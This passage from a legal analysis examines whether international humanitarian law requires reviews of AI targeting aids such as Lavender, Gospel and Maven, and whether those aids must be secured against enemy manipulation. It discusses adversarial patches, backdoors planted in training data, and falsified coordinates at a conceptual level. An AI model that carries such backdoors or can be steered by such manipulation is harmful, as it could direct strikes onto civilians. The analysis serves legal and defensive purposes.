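Public knowledge of Lavender and Gospel comes largely from press investigations, on which Buchan relies. Lavender reportedly combines data from many sources to mark people as suspected members, including low-ranking ones, of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Gospel similarly marks buildings and other structures. Human analysts check the suggestions, and senior intelligence officers decide whom or what to target. Other staff then plan when, where and how to attack. Israel often pairs Lavender with a system called Where's Daddy?,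 which tracks marked people to their homes.

In their 2017 paper, the Netherlands and Switzerland proposed testing whether an item is an "integral element" of a weapon system. Their example was a targeting sensor that a state buys and installs as part of a missile system. Reviewers must consider that sensor when they review the missile. The mapping tool is not an integral element, since the missile can fly without it.

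Lavender and Gospel probably aren't integral elements either, because people interrupt the process at several points between identifying a target and engaging it. Buchan in effect contrasts them with Iron Dome, Israel's air-defence system, which identifies incoming rockets, predicts whether they will hit a populated area and decides whether to intercept them. Buchan considers all of Iron Dome a weapon system because nothing interrupts that process.

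How much these interruptions matter depends on what the people do. Blanchard and Bruun note that Gospel reportedly produces recommendations in rapid cycles, with little friction between a recommendation and a strike. If officers merely approve what the software proposes, the software works much like an autonomous weapon. The integral-element test is hard to apply to targeting aids before they are used, because a reviewer can't tell from the software's specification how carefully officers will check its output.

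### Does it directly affect offensive capability?

The answer for Lavender and Gospel is clearer under McClelland's definition of means. Buchan concludes that both are means of warfare, as is Where's Daddy?, because they help operators identify enemy forces and structures and so directly affect Israel's offensive capability. This holds even though humans make the final decision. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* takes the same view of Gospel and another Israeli system, Fire Factory, because they facilitate military actions and guide operational decisions.

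Reviewers already examine the missile's sensor with the missile, so it doesn't have to meet McClelland's definition to be reviewed. Buchan says systems that map the terrain, or that ships and aircraft use for navigation, are not means of warfare.

The word "direct" is hard to apply. To do so, Buchan borrows a rule from earlier research on legal reviews, under which a surveillance system needs a review if it collects and processes information "used in the targeting process". That rule may well cover some mapping tools, such as one that marks hospitals and schools and that planners check before every strike on a town. An enemy who deleted a hospital from that map could cause an unlawful strike without touching any software that nominates targets. Excluding mapping tools from review makes sense if they show only hills and rivers, but is hard to justify if officers rely on them to avoid protected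 buildings.

### Klonowska's four criteria

Klonowska proposes four criteria that concentrate on what an item does in military decision-making:

1. **Legal risk.** The law prohibits the item or its expected use, or its intended use could break the law.
2. **Integral role.** It will be an integral part of critical decisions, such as the choice of targets, within a chain of events that leads to harm.
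3. **Actionable information.** It interprets, translates or filters information before people see it. A video feed only displays a scene, whereas target-recognition software tells the viewer what is in it.
4. **Use in hostilities.** Its intended use is in the conduct of hostilities, in support of critical military decisions.

An item that meets all four should be reviewed before use. Klonowska's example is face-recognition software that helps soldiers or drone operators choose targets but tends to misidentify certain women. Its recommendations could lead to unlawful attacks even though the software never fires a weapon itself.

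As publicly described, Lavender and Gospel meet all four criteria. A mapping tool that only displays terrain fails the third, but one that marks buildings as probable enemy positions would probably meet all four. The criteria make little difference for the missile's sensor because it is already part of a weapon.

The first criterion is slightly circular, because a review is meant to find out whether using the item could break the law. It works only as a low threshold, which is whether a wrong output could plausibly contribute to an unlawful attack. A targeting aid will nearly always meet it, especially if an enemy can manipulate the aid. The other criteria therefore mostly determine which systems need review. These criteria are Klonowska's proposal for how states should read Article 36, and no state has to adopt them.

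The table applies the tests to the three examples.

| Test | Terrain-mapping tool | Missile's targeting sensor | Lavender and Gospel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integral element of a weapon system (Netherlands and Switzerland) | No | Yes | Probably not, if officers make real decisions before a strike |
| Direct impact on offensive capability (McClelland) | No, according to Buchan | Already covered as part of the missile | Yes, according to Buchan |
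| Klonowska's four criteria | No, if it only displays terrain | Already covered as part of the missile | Yes |

### The case for a narrow reading

Sari and Evans (2026) take a much narrower view of advisory software in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*. They conclude that a fictional system that recommends strikes to a British commander is neither a means nor a method of attack. However, they are discussing Article 57, which requires attackers to choose "means and methods of attack" that limit civilian harm, rather than Article 36.

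Sari and Evans consider a means of attack to be a weapon or the related equipment it needs to operate as intended. A bomb will explode whether or not software recommended the target, so by this definition the software is not a means of attack. A method of attack is a way of delivering the bomb's physical effect, such as aerial bombardment. Someone who prepares slides to brief a commander is not using a method of attack, and Sari and Evans think the same is true of software that informs the commander's decision. They would reach a different conclusion if other assets attacked the nominated targets without any further decision, because automating the decision to attack would be a distinct method.

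This reasoning is hard to apply to Article 36, which refers to means and methods of "warfare", because warfare includes much that happens before an attack, such as finding the enemy. Sari and Evans also accept that a commander who relies on an aid without enough assurance that its output meets the legal requirements may be using a "method of combat" that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. If careless reliance on an aid can be a method, a state that plans to rely on one routinely has good reason to review that practice beforehand.

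US practice is narrower than any of these tests except perhaps the integral-element test. By policy, the United States reviews weapons and weapon systems, but not means or methods of warfare more generally. A 1979 US Army regulation limited weapon systems to components with "a direct injuring or damaging effect". Software that proposes targets has no such effect. Maven would therefore need a weapons review only if some part of it counted as part of a weapon system, even though officials credit it with helping US forces strike thousands of targets.

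### Advisory and autonomous systems

Blanchard and Bruun (2025) conclude that autonomous weapons are clearly subject to Article 36. It is less clear whether decision-support systems are, especially components such as critical software, and states have not yet addressed the question systematically.

The two kinds of system also raise different legal concerns. The user of an autonomous weapon has to judge distinction and proportionality before switching it on, and that judgement may be out of date by the time the weapon strikes. If a bus stops beside the target after the weapon is switched on, nobody may be able to reconsider. The user of a targeting aid makes the judgement after seeing the aid's output, so the concern is how far the law allows the user to rely on that output. Both kinds of system share the technical weaknesses of AI, including exposure to manipulation.

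Blanchard and Bruun warn against treating the two categories as fixed. Much depends on what the software is connected to and who must approve a strike. In some experimental programmes, an advisory system connects to a fire-control system and can automatically cue a weapon for its human user. The model that identifies the target may be the same as in an unconnected system, but there are far fewer steps between a wrong output and a strike. If states reviewed only systems that work without a human, they could avoid a review by adding a person who approves everything.

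### The wording agreed in Geneva

A UN group of government experts on autonomous weapons may have complicated matters further. On 4 September 2026 it adopted a report that describes a lethal autonomous weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operating the system. This wording is part of a set of elements for a possible future instrument and does not amend Article 36.

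Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that it could nevertheless bring supporting software into mandatory review. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which suggested that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to operate. Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends useful data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so under that wording the station would not have been part of the weapon system.

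The final text requires only that the components operate together. The group's chair said that this meant the same as the earlier wording and avoided terms that delegations might understand differently. Sari doubts that the meaning is the same, because engineers integrate components on purpose, whereas components in a network can work together much more loosely. For example, one drone may find a vehicle, software elsewhere may identify it, and whichever launcher is closest may fire. The next attack might involve a different drone and launcher, so it may be impossible to say in advance which components make up the weapon system.

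The word "capable" widens the description again, because a component might count if it could contribute to an autonomous attack, even if it has never done so. Sari concludes that states may have to treat assets that are neither weapons nor means of warfare as parts of a weapon system, and that Article 36 could then require states to review them. He adds that it is unclear whether the states intended this.

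This argument has limited effect on most targeting aids because it applies only if the combination can work without human intervention. Lavender and Gospel reportedly send their suggestions to people, so the new wording alone would not make them part of an autonomous weapon system. That could change if the same software also supplied targets to a weapon that needs no approval, or if operators could switch off the human approval step, as Patriot operators can with auto-fire mode. The argument therefore matters most for large networked platforms, where one program serves many weapons.

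### Would a wide reading cover almost all military software?

A wide reading of Article 36 could cover nearly all military software, because nearly all of it contributes to fighting in some way. A fuel-planning program affects which aircraft can fly, and a maintenance schedule affects which guns can fire. Reviewing all of it would take lawyers, engineers and test data that many states don't have. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons at all. Asking states to review thousands of programs might leave them less time for the most dangerous ones, or lead officials to fill in review forms without much thought.

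Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja recognise part of this problem in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). They note that armed forces have used software for decades without significant legal concern, and that a key challenge is finding the time and resources to review systems that developers keep changing. But they think an overly legalistic approach to Article 36 would make reviews less useful. They favour the lawyer Damian Copeland's approach, in which reviewers look at what a system does and whether international law regulates that function.

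Under this approach, much military software would need only a brief check. Sari and Evans say that a program for planning supplies or vehicle maintenance is unlikely to raise any question under the law of armed conflict, while one that nominates targets almost certainly will. Suppose a defence ministry buys 200 software products in a year and six of them influence the choice of targets. It would need to do 200 short checks and six full reviews. Klonowska's criteria on actionable information and use in hostilities would produce a similar division.

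Reviews can also vary in depth. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano suggest extending to AI some approaches from the law on cyber weapons, where unclear definitions have caused the same problem. Experts in that field have proposed "software reviews" and legal reviews of particular operations. Germany, for instance, reviews cyber tools alongside operational planning. A review at that stage would take less work than a full one, but it would come after the ministry has bought the system, when planners have little time to examine how the supplier built it.

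These replies answer most of the objection about cost, provided someone with enough technical knowledge does the initial check. A program that looks like ordinary logistics software may also supply data to a targeting aid, which no one could tell from its name.

A review might also achieve little. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* argues that Lavender and Gospel could in principle pass an Article 36 review, and that the greater problem is how forces use them, in particular the speed and volume of target generation. This is a good argument against reviewing only the software, but a weaker one against reviewing advisory systems at all, because Article 36 requires states to consider whether use would be unlawful in "some" circumstances. A reviewer could approve a system on condition that analysts check every target against a separate source, and could refuse approval if the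 planned pace left no time for the check.

### What happens to security without a review

Sari and Evans point out that Article 36 is one of the few rules of IHL directly concerned with design and development. If a targeting aid falls outside it, the rules on attack still apply, but much later and to different people. An officer planning a strike can compare the aid's recommendation with a recent drone image, but can't search the model for a backdoor or find out who labelled its training data.

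Sari and Evans accept that commanders don't have to test their systems personally and may rely on the people who developed and checked them. This reliance works only if those people considered what the law requires. The part of the British Ministry of Defence's detailed AI guidance that covers ethics and law has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law. The guidance's passages on assurance, the process of establishing that a system is fit for use, don't mention the law.

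Armed forces have reason to test an aid's security whether or not Article 36 applies, because they don't want an enemy to fool it. But they may pay too little attention to errors that mainly endanger civilians. Testers will probably look first for failures that endanger their own soldiers, such as missing disguised tanks. A legal reviewer would also have to consider whether the aid might mistake a flour truck for an ammunition carrier, even if that error made little difference to military performance.

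Reviewing only the weapon also leaves a gap. Suppose a state reviews a missile and its targeting sensor and finds both accurate and secure, but the missile receives its coordinates from an advisory system that nobody reviewed. An enemy who can make that system recommend a bakery as a target can misdirect the missile without tampering with it.

This gap is larger when a company develops software independently of any government. Article 36 does not apply to the company, so the first legal check normally comes when a state considers buying the product. If the state decides that the product isn't a weapon, means or method of warfare, Article 36 doesn't require a check at that point either. A backdoor planted during training could then reach a command post without any lawyer having asked how the supplier built the model.

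A review also gives reviewers the authority to limit how forces use a system. Buchan argues that if technical experts can't convince the reviewers that an AI system is secure, the reviewers may have to restrict it to stable and predictable environments or require direct human control at all times. Without a review, a state can still impose such limits through policy, but Article 36 doesn't require it to consider them.

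## Does the law require security against manipulation before a system is fielded?

No treaty article requires a weapon or a targeting aid to be secure against hacking or deception, so any such duty has to come from rules that states wrote for other purposes. *Cybersecurity of weapon systems* (Kajander, Liivoja and Naagel, 2025) discusses the requirements of international law together with technical standards, which makes sense because a legal duty to secure a weapon is hard to apply without a measure of how secure is enough.

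A requirement to secure a system against manipulation before it is fielded could come from Article 36, the ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks, the duty in the Geneva Conventions to "respect and ensure respect" for IHL, or human rights law. Together these give good support for a duty to find out whether an enemy could manipulate the system in ways that endanger civilians, and to act on the findings, but not for a duty to make manipulation impossible, which no engineer could fulfil.

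### Article 36

Article 36 requires a state to "determine" whether other rules would prohibit the use of a new weapon, but it doesn't itself prohibit any weapon. Security therefore matters under Article 36 only if manipulation could cause the use of a system to break one of those rules. A state may well breach Article 36 if it fields a system without considering whether an enemy could manipulate it into harming civilians, but fielding a system that is easy to fool isn't a breach in itself.

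Buchan lists exposure to attack as one of four reasons why AI is hard to review, along with unexplained behaviour, poor training data and learning after deployment. Buchan therefore says that technical experts must satisfy the reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, and restricting the system's use wouldn't be enough, the reviewers may decide that the force can't use it at all.

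This puts the burden of proof on those who want to field the system. Buchan cites no treaty text or state practice for this, but the word "determine" supports it somewhat. A state that has no evidence about what an enemy could do to its targeting aid has only guessed, not determined, that the aid is lawful.

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol. The others have this duty only if it is also part of customary law, which Buchan finds difficult to establish. When nearly every state has joined a treaty, few remain whose conduct could show that states follow the rule without being bound by the treaty, a problem lawyers call the Baxter paradox. Buchan knows of only two states outside the Protocol that review their weapons, Israel and the United States. The United States has said it doesn't regard Article 36 as customary law, and Israel seems to take a similar position. Any legal duty to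 secure Maven probably has to come from a source other than Article 36.

### The ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks

Article 51(4) of the Protocol prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those using a method or means of combat that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective" or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires. Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano, writing for the Lieber Institute, say a review under the law of armed conflict has to begin with this test. Their example is a cyber tool designed to hit everyone who uses a certain website, whether or not they are combatants. *Scenario 10*, a worked example from NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn (CCDCOE), applies the same test to malware that can't distinguish civilian computer systems from military ones.

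The word "cannot" sets a high bar. A detector that misreads a few painted trucks can still help direct attacks at military objectives the rest of the time. The case is different if an enemy can choose the result whenever it likes. Schneier's *Vulnerabilities in Weapons Systems* mentions that hackers might retarget a missile in mid-air. If this were easy, someone could direct the missile at a specific objective, but the force that fired it could not do so reliably.

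Courts have looked at how a weapon performs in the circumstances of its use. In 2007 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered the Orkan rockets that Croatian Serb forces had fired at Zagreb from about 50 kilometres away. It found that the rockets could not hit specific targets at that range, and it treated their use against a city as indiscriminate. Firing the same rockets from much closer, or at a large base in open country, might have been lawful. By analogy, a reviewer should measure how a targeting aid performs under the interference it will probably meet, because its score on clean images does not measure that. But the tribunal set no general limit on how inaccurate a weapon may be, and nobody has set one for manipulated software.

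The ban is therefore a weak basis for a duty to secure most vulnerable decision aids. It covers only the extreme cases, and these are rarer when an officer checks the aid's recommendations before a weapon is used, because the force can still direct its attack properly if the officer rejects a bad one.

### The duty to ensure respect

Common Article 1, which opens all four Geneva Conventions of 1949, obliges states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the Conventions, and lawyers widely read it as covering IHL as a whole. The United States and Israel are parties to the Conventions, so the article applies to them even though Article 36 doesn't bind them.

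Buchan thinks Common Article 1 requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare before fielding them. A state has to guarantee that its own forces respect IHL, and it can hardly do that if it gives them equipment without examining whether they can use it lawfully. The ICRC took the same position in 2019. Buchan also accepts that this duty is narrower than the one in Article 36. It covers only IHL and arises only before the weapon enters service, whereas Article 36 applies from the first study onwards.

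The later starting point is a drawback for security. A state that begins its review of a targeting aid just before fielding may find that the supplier has deleted the training data, or that replacing a suspect model would delay the programme by a year. But Common Article 1 extends beyond the armed forces. On Buchan's reading, a state must do everything possible to ensure that private companies under its jurisdiction don't develop or supply weapons, means or methods that fail to comply with IHL. This duty might cover a company that knowingly sells a targeting aid with a flaw that lets outsiders choose the targets, though applying it to every software bug would go too far.

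The duty to ensure respect is usually understood as a duty of diligence. The state must make every reasonable effort to achieve the result, but it isn't automatically at fault if it fails. This standard suits security because a defender can work carefully and still lose to a clever attacker. The state must make more effort when the danger is greater and when it knows more about that danger.

Deriving a security duty in this way faces a serious objection. An officer who takes every feasible precaution and is still deceived has not broken the rules on attack. If nobody broke the rules, the state can argue that its forces respected IHL throughout and that Common Article 1 required nothing more.

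A duty to *ensure* respect applies in advance, which weakens the argument. Suppose a state knows that a cheap printed patch causes its aid to label civilian cars as military trucks, and fields the aid without telling the officers who will use it. Some of them will probably check its labels less than if they had known. The state has made unlawful attacks more likely, even if a particular officer is blameless. The case for a security requirement is weaker for flaws the state didn't know about, since it then depends on whether a diligent state would have looked for them.

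### Human rights law

Reviewers under Article 36 must also consider "any other rule of international law" that binds their state, and Buchan includes human rights law among these rules. The obvious right to consider is the right to life. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, stated that countries developing or acquiring weapons must always consider the effect on that right. An aid that an enemy could use to cause civilian deaths affects it.

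But human rights law probably adds little to IHL on this point. During hostilities, whether a killing is arbitrary depends largely on whether it complied with IHL, and therefore on the same rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. States also disagree about how far their human rights duties extend to people abroad. Vestner and Borgesano note that human rights obligations can guide reviews of AI, but no clear practice has emerged even for cyber weapons, which states have been reviewing for longer.

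Human rights law, through the right to privacy, gives a reason to protect data that the rules on attack don't clearly give. Buchan discusses AI systems that watch whole urban populations for threats, and asks whether civilians and combatants keep their right to privacy in war. States bound by the European Convention on Human Rights also have to consider the European Court's eight-part test for mass surveillance. A targeting aid may hold the movements and phone records of many thousands of people. An intruder who copies those records may endanger those people without changing the aid's recommendations.

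Some lawyers would add the Martens Clause, under which people remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers their case. Buchan finds that state practice doesn't support reading the clause as a free-standing rule, and treats it as a help in interpreting other rules. If it were a free-standing rule, a reviewer could perhaps reject an insecure aid as contrary to public conscience, but would still get little guidance from the clause on how much security is enough.

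### Is enemy interference part of "normal or expected use"?

Article 36 remains the best source for the states it binds, but its reach depends on the phrase "normal or expected use", which is not in its text. Reviewers judge a weapon by that use rather than by every possible misuse. Buchan states the test in these terms, and *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence* (2021) describes Australian reviews of autonomous weapons in the same way. The ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews explains that the test is limited in this way because soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. For example, a soldier can shoot a prisoner with an ordinary rifle, but no state would reject the rifle for that reason.

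Is an enemy's interference a possible misuse, which the reviewer may ignore, or part of the expected use?

The case for including security against manipulation in a legal review begins with the point that enemy manipulation is not misuse. A soldier who shoots a prisoner misuses his own force's rifle by deciding to break the law, whereas an officer who relies on a manipulated targeting aid is using it as the manual describes. The enemy's interference is a condition of that use, like fog or darkness, except that the enemy chooses it to do the most damage. A targeting aid used in wartime always faces an enemy, and writers on legal reviews whom Buchan cites say that a state has to take account of the environment in which it means to use a weapon and of the weapon's foreseeable effects.

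Interference is also easy to predict. Russian crews have put tyres on bombers and stripes on trucks to confuse machine vision. Olejnik's *The Risk of Cyberattacks on Weapons Systems* cites a 2018 report by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, which found that testers routinely discovered serious vulnerabilities in US weapons under development, including some that let them take full control. After such a report, a defence ministry can't easily argue that hacking is too remote a risk to consider.

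Maria Tolppa, a researcher at NATO's cyber defence centre, argues in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2026 Series* (2026) that a review should examine an AI system as a force expects to use it, rather than the algorithm in isolation. The review should cover the system's data, how people work with it, its foreseeable failures, and its "vulnerability to cyber manipulation or deception". She adds that technology can make a wrong conclusion based on manipulated data look precise, which makes it harder to question. She doesn't claim that states already conduct reviews this way.

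The opposing argument starts from the word "employment" in Article 36, which it takes to mean the reviewing state's own use of its weapon. If an enemy hacks into a missile and steers it into a town, the enemy has attacked the town. The rules that bind the enemy govern that attack, and it would be odd to blame the missile's owner. IHL also allows for attackers sometimes being deceived. Article 37 of the Protocol expressly permits ruses of war such as camouflage, decoys and false information.

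Every weapon has countermeasures. Jamming can throw a satellite-guided bomb off course, and flares can draw a heat-seeking missile away from an aircraft. Nobody thinks these weapons are unlawful as a result. If vulnerability were enough to fail a review, armed forces might have to give up guided bombs for unguided ones, which would be much worse for civilians. An enemy could also get its opponent's best systems withdrawn by finding a flaw in each. Since no known defence protects an AI model against every attack, no AI system could pass.

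The argument from countermeasures is right that a vulnerability doesn't make a system unlawful, but a reviewer still shouldn't ignore it. For the satellite-guided bomb, the reviewer should ask where it lands when somebody jams it. If it usually lands 20 metres from its target, the reviewer may only need to warn commanders. If it could fly on for several kilometres, the reviewer should restrict its use near towns.

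The argument about who carried out the attack is much weaker for a targeting aid than for a weapon the enemy has taken over completely, because an officer who accepts a manipulated recommendation still decides to attack and still owes civilians in the area the usual protection. Under Article 51(8), one side's violations don't release the other from its obligations towards civilians, including the obligation to take precautions. A lawful ruse such as camouflage isn't a violation, but it would be strange if an attacker owed civilians less care when the enemy used camouflage than when it broke the law.

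### Foreseeability and scale

Much of the remaining disagreement is about which attacks a reviewer should have foreseen and how much harm those attacks could do. Vestner and Borgesano hold that states need not foresee all possible misuses, but must apply "higher diligence" to AI systems that learn, because the results of learning may be unpredictable. They don't define this standard. It seems reasonable to extend it to systems whose training data an enemy can influence, since the enemy can then affect what they learn.

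Foreseeability has to apply to kinds of attack, not to their details. Only the attacker knows a backdoor's trigger, so if the reviewer had to foresee the exact trigger, no backdoor would be foreseeable and a state could ignore the risk. A reviewer can foresee that a hostile supplier might plant a backdoor, and can ask who trained the model and who could have altered the data. But nobody can fairly criticise a state for missing a type of attack that no researcher had yet thought of.

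Likelihood also depends on the enemy's motives. An enemy nearly always wants to hide its own trucks, so attacks that cause an aid to miss targets are the easiest to foresee. It has less obvious reasons to make civilian trucks look military, especially if the civilians are its own, but it might do so to use up the attacker's missiles, discredit the attacker, or hide its own trucks among hundreds of false ones. Harm to civilians can also be a side effect. If a force sets up a dummy gun beside a farmhouse to draw fire away from the real one, and the aid recommends striking the dummy, the family in the farmhouse is in danger even though neither side meant to harm them.

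Scale separates software from older equipment. A decoy tank may attract one missile. A pattern that fools a model may work on every copy of the model and on every vehicle that carries the pattern. A simple formula shows what matters:

$$W = n \times s \times (1-c)$$

Here $W$ is the expected number of wrongful strikes, $n$ is the number of civilian vehicles that carry the pattern, $s$ is the attack success rate, and $c$ is the share of wrong recommendations that officers catch. The formula assumes that the force would strike every target that passes the check.

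Suppose the enemy gets the pattern onto 50 civilian trucks, the attack works on 40 per cent of them, and officers catch 90 per cent of the errors. The formula gives $50 \times 0.4 \times 0.1 = 2$ wrongful strikes. If the officers are rushed and catch only half the errors, it gives 10. Without the pattern, an aid that mistakes one civilian truck in a hundred for a military one would produce 0.05 wrongful strikes from the same 50 trucks if officers catch 90 per cent of the errors. These numbers are invented, but they show that a reviewer who knows only the ordinary error rate could underestimate wrongful strikes by a factor of 40, and that the human check affects the result as much as the model's resistance does.

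A reviewer would find it hard to defend leaving out an attack that is easy to foresee and could kill many civilians. The reviewer can reasonably leave a far-fetched attack to the engineers if the worst it could do is waste a missile. Lawyers can still disagree about the cases between these, such as a backdoor from a trusted supplier, which is unlikely but could do great harm.

### Failure and redirection against civilians

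Some manipulation only makes a system fail, while some turns it against civilians. Schneier contrasts a retargeted missile with a tank that won't start. The tank's failure is a military problem for its owner and doesn't violate any right that IHL gives civilians.

In CCDCOE's fictional *Scenario 22*, hackers first feed a state's air-defence network a false picture of the sky, so that it doesn't report incoming bombers. The defence fails, but it doesn't attack anyone. The hackers also put malware into the air-defence missiles. Some explode on their launch pads, and others fly off course and hit population centres in the state that fired them. The hackers may have wanted only to disable the missiles, so a reviewer can't assume that an attack meant to break a system will leave civilians unharmed.

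For a targeting aid, the result depends on which output the enemy changes.

| What the manipulated aid does | Probable result if nobody notices | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Misses a military truck | The truck escapes | Military effectiveness |
| Reports civilians who aren't there | The force calls off a lawful strike | Military effectiveness |
| Labels a flour truck as an ammunition carrier | The force attacks civilians | Distinction |
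| Leaves out civilians who are in a building | The force expects too little civilian harm | Proportionality and precautions |
| Drops a hospital from the map | Planners don't know to avoid it | Distinction and precautions |

The last two rows describe failures in the technical sense, since the aid misses something that is there. These failures endanger civilians because the missing information would have protected them. Reviewers should therefore ask what the officer would have done with the correct output, rather than sort vulnerabilities by whether the model overlooks things or invents them.

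This distinction also resolves an apparent contradiction in Buchan's article. Buchan writes that experts must satisfy reviewers that an AI system is secure, but also that Article 36 doesn't require a technical review of a weapon's efficiency. Efficiency is how well a system serves the force that owns it, and Article 36 allows a state to buy a tank detector that misses half of all tanks. Security becomes a legal matter when the reviewer needs technical facts to decide whether using the system would break the law.

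One test can produce findings that matter for military effectiveness and findings that matter for the law. For example, a report might find that a printed patch hides tanks from the detector 60 per cent of the time and makes civilian cars look like military trucks 30 per cent of the time. The general should worry about the missed tanks, but the lawyer should worry about the misidentified cars, and needs to know how easily an enemy could produce the patch and whether officers would notice it. Buchan doesn't expect reviewers to be technology experts, but they need to understand the training and the test results well enough to see which findings bear on the law.

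### Unlawful in all circumstances, in some or in none

A vulnerable aid would be unlawful in all circumstances only if the enemy could turn it against civilians wherever the force might use it, and no feasible check or restriction would prevent this. Advisory systems will rarely meet that description, because a force can usually require a second source before it strikes. The hardest case may be an aid whose supplier has tampered with the training data to plant a trigger that testers can't find. Restricting where or in what weather the force uses the aid then helps little, because the enemy decides when the trigger appears. If the force also plans to strike too quickly for anyone to verify the targets, the reviewer should refuse approval. The same software might pass later if the plan allowed time for verification, because the reviewer judges the system together with its expected use.

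Most aids with a dangerous vulnerability will be unlawful in some circumstances, and the reviewer's task is to define those circumstances in conditions of use. Buchan describes an armed autonomous vehicle that distinguishes combatants from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well otherwise. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist of these conditions, and commanders can check the weather before they send the vehicle out.

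Manipulation is harder to cover in a checklist. An instruction not to use the aid while the enemy is interfering with it would be useless, because a successful attack gives the officer no sign of trouble. The conditions for using the aid have to refer to things officers can observe or control. A reviewer might allow the aid to nominate warships on the open sea as targets but not trucks in a town, or require a recent image from a sensor that doesn't feed the aid's model.

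A vulnerability that only helps military targets escape never makes an aid unlawful. The Russian stripes are probably an example. If they cause a detector to overlook military trucks, the detector may be a poor purchase, but it is still lawful. The reviewer should nevertheless ask how the force would respond. Operators who keep missing striped trucks might lower the confidence level at which the software reports vehicles. It would then find more of the striped trucks, but would probably also mark more civilian trucks as targets.

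## Who is responsible when an attack is based on a manipulated recommendation?

Approval under Article 36 doesn't settle who is responsible for a particular strike. Once a targeting aid is in use, Article 57 places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Rosalie Greipl points out that this is one of the few phrases in IHL that clearly imply a human decision-maker. The duty covers both the staff who put a flour truck on a target list and the officer who approves the strike, even if an enemy manipulated their software. The enemy may also be responsible, since the manipulation helped cause the deaths.

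### What the user of a targeting aid must do

Article 57 requires planners to do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is military. States generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including the military situation. Staff planning next week's strike on a warehouse can check far more than a crew under fire.

The law judges officers' decisions by the information reasonably available at the time, not by what an inquiry finds later. Officers who made every feasible check and were still deceived by the enemy therefore haven't broken this rule.

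Reasonably available information includes more than what the aid displays. If a drone is free to look at a truck and nobody sends it, failing to get the image still counts against the planners. Similarly, an officer who should have read the aid's manual can't plead ignorance of its warning that a printed patch makes the aid mistake civilian cars for military trucks. If the defence ministry never passed the warning on, the officer may be blameless and the fault lies higher up.

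If checks leave doubt about whether a house, a school or another object normally used by civilians is serving a military purpose, Article 52(3) of Additional Protocol I requires the officer to presume that it is not. A high confidence score from a decision aid doesn't remove that doubt if the officer has reason to think somebody has tampered with the aid.

### When a known weakness makes reliance unreasonable

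Every AI model has weaknesses, so knowing that a system has some can't by itself make relying on it unreasonable. Kwik (2024) argues in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* that commanders may trust their own force's favourable weapon review, but must stay alert to signs in the field that an enemy has compromised the system or is trying to deceive it. Such signs might include a sudden rise in detections, or several trucks that the system labels as military and that all carry the same odd sticker.

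A specific warning changes how much weight a recommendation deserves. Suppose an aid marks 40 trucks a day as military, and 38 of them are. The enemy then spreads a pattern that makes the aid mark eight civilian trucks a day as well. The military share of marked trucks falls from 95 per cent to 79 per cent (38 of 48). An officer who knows about the pattern and still treats every mark as 95 per cent reliable is ignoring available information.

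The officer may not have to switch the aid off. If a drone can inspect a marked truck in five minutes and the truck isn't about to attack anyone, the officer should wait for the drone. If nobody can inspect the truck, the officer may have to refrain from attacking it.

Time pressure is a weaker excuse if the force created it. A crew with 20 seconds to respond to incoming fire may have no feasible way to check the recommendation, but a headquarters that allows its analysts 20 seconds per target because it wants a longer list of strikes could give them more time.

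The duty also covers the upkeep of the system. Article 57(1) requires constant care to spare civilians. Kwik cites weapons law specialist William Boothby's view that this obliges a force to do everything feasible to keep its systems robust against known interference that would make their use indiscriminate. A force that learns of a dangerous patch after a favourable review can't rely on that review.

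### Checks that share the same bad data

A check is independent only if the trick that fooled the aid wouldn't also fool the check. Let $A$ be the event that the aid makes a wrong recommendation and $B$ the event that the check misses the error. The chance of both is

$$\Pr(A)\times\Pr(B\mid A)$$

If an analyst's check normally misses one in ten of the targeting aid's errors, it prevents 90 per cent of the wrongful strikes that the aid would otherwise cause. But if the aid and the analyst both use coordinates that a hacker has changed, the analyst will almost always miss the error, and the check will prevent almost none of these strikes.

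Which check works depends on what the enemy changed.

| What the enemy did | Could an analyst notice it in the same image? | A more independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Put a pattern on a civilian truck | Usually, if the image is sharp | Look at the image without the aid's label, then send a drone |
| Built a realistic dummy gun | Probably not | Look for heat, radio signals and crew activity |
| Changed a target's coordinates | No | Get the position from a source outside the network |
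| Removed a hospital from the map | No | Consult a separately kept list of protected sites |

The same image is therefore sometimes good enough, provided the analyst sees the original and not just a map symbol that says "ammunition carrier".

Bad data can also cause targeting errors without enemy interference. On 28 February 2026, a US strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site, and gives a UN count of 157 deaths. The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi's *മിനാബ് സ്‌കൂളിലെ കൂട്ടക്കൊല* (2026) reports that the causes included outdated intelligence and faults in AI-assisted targeting. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, so the software's role remained unresolved.

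According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), US Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. This could work well if the verifying AI uses fresh data from other sources. If it uses the same records as the system that recommended the target, it will probably confirm the mistakes in them, including any that an enemy planted.

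### Does a human in the loop solve the problem?

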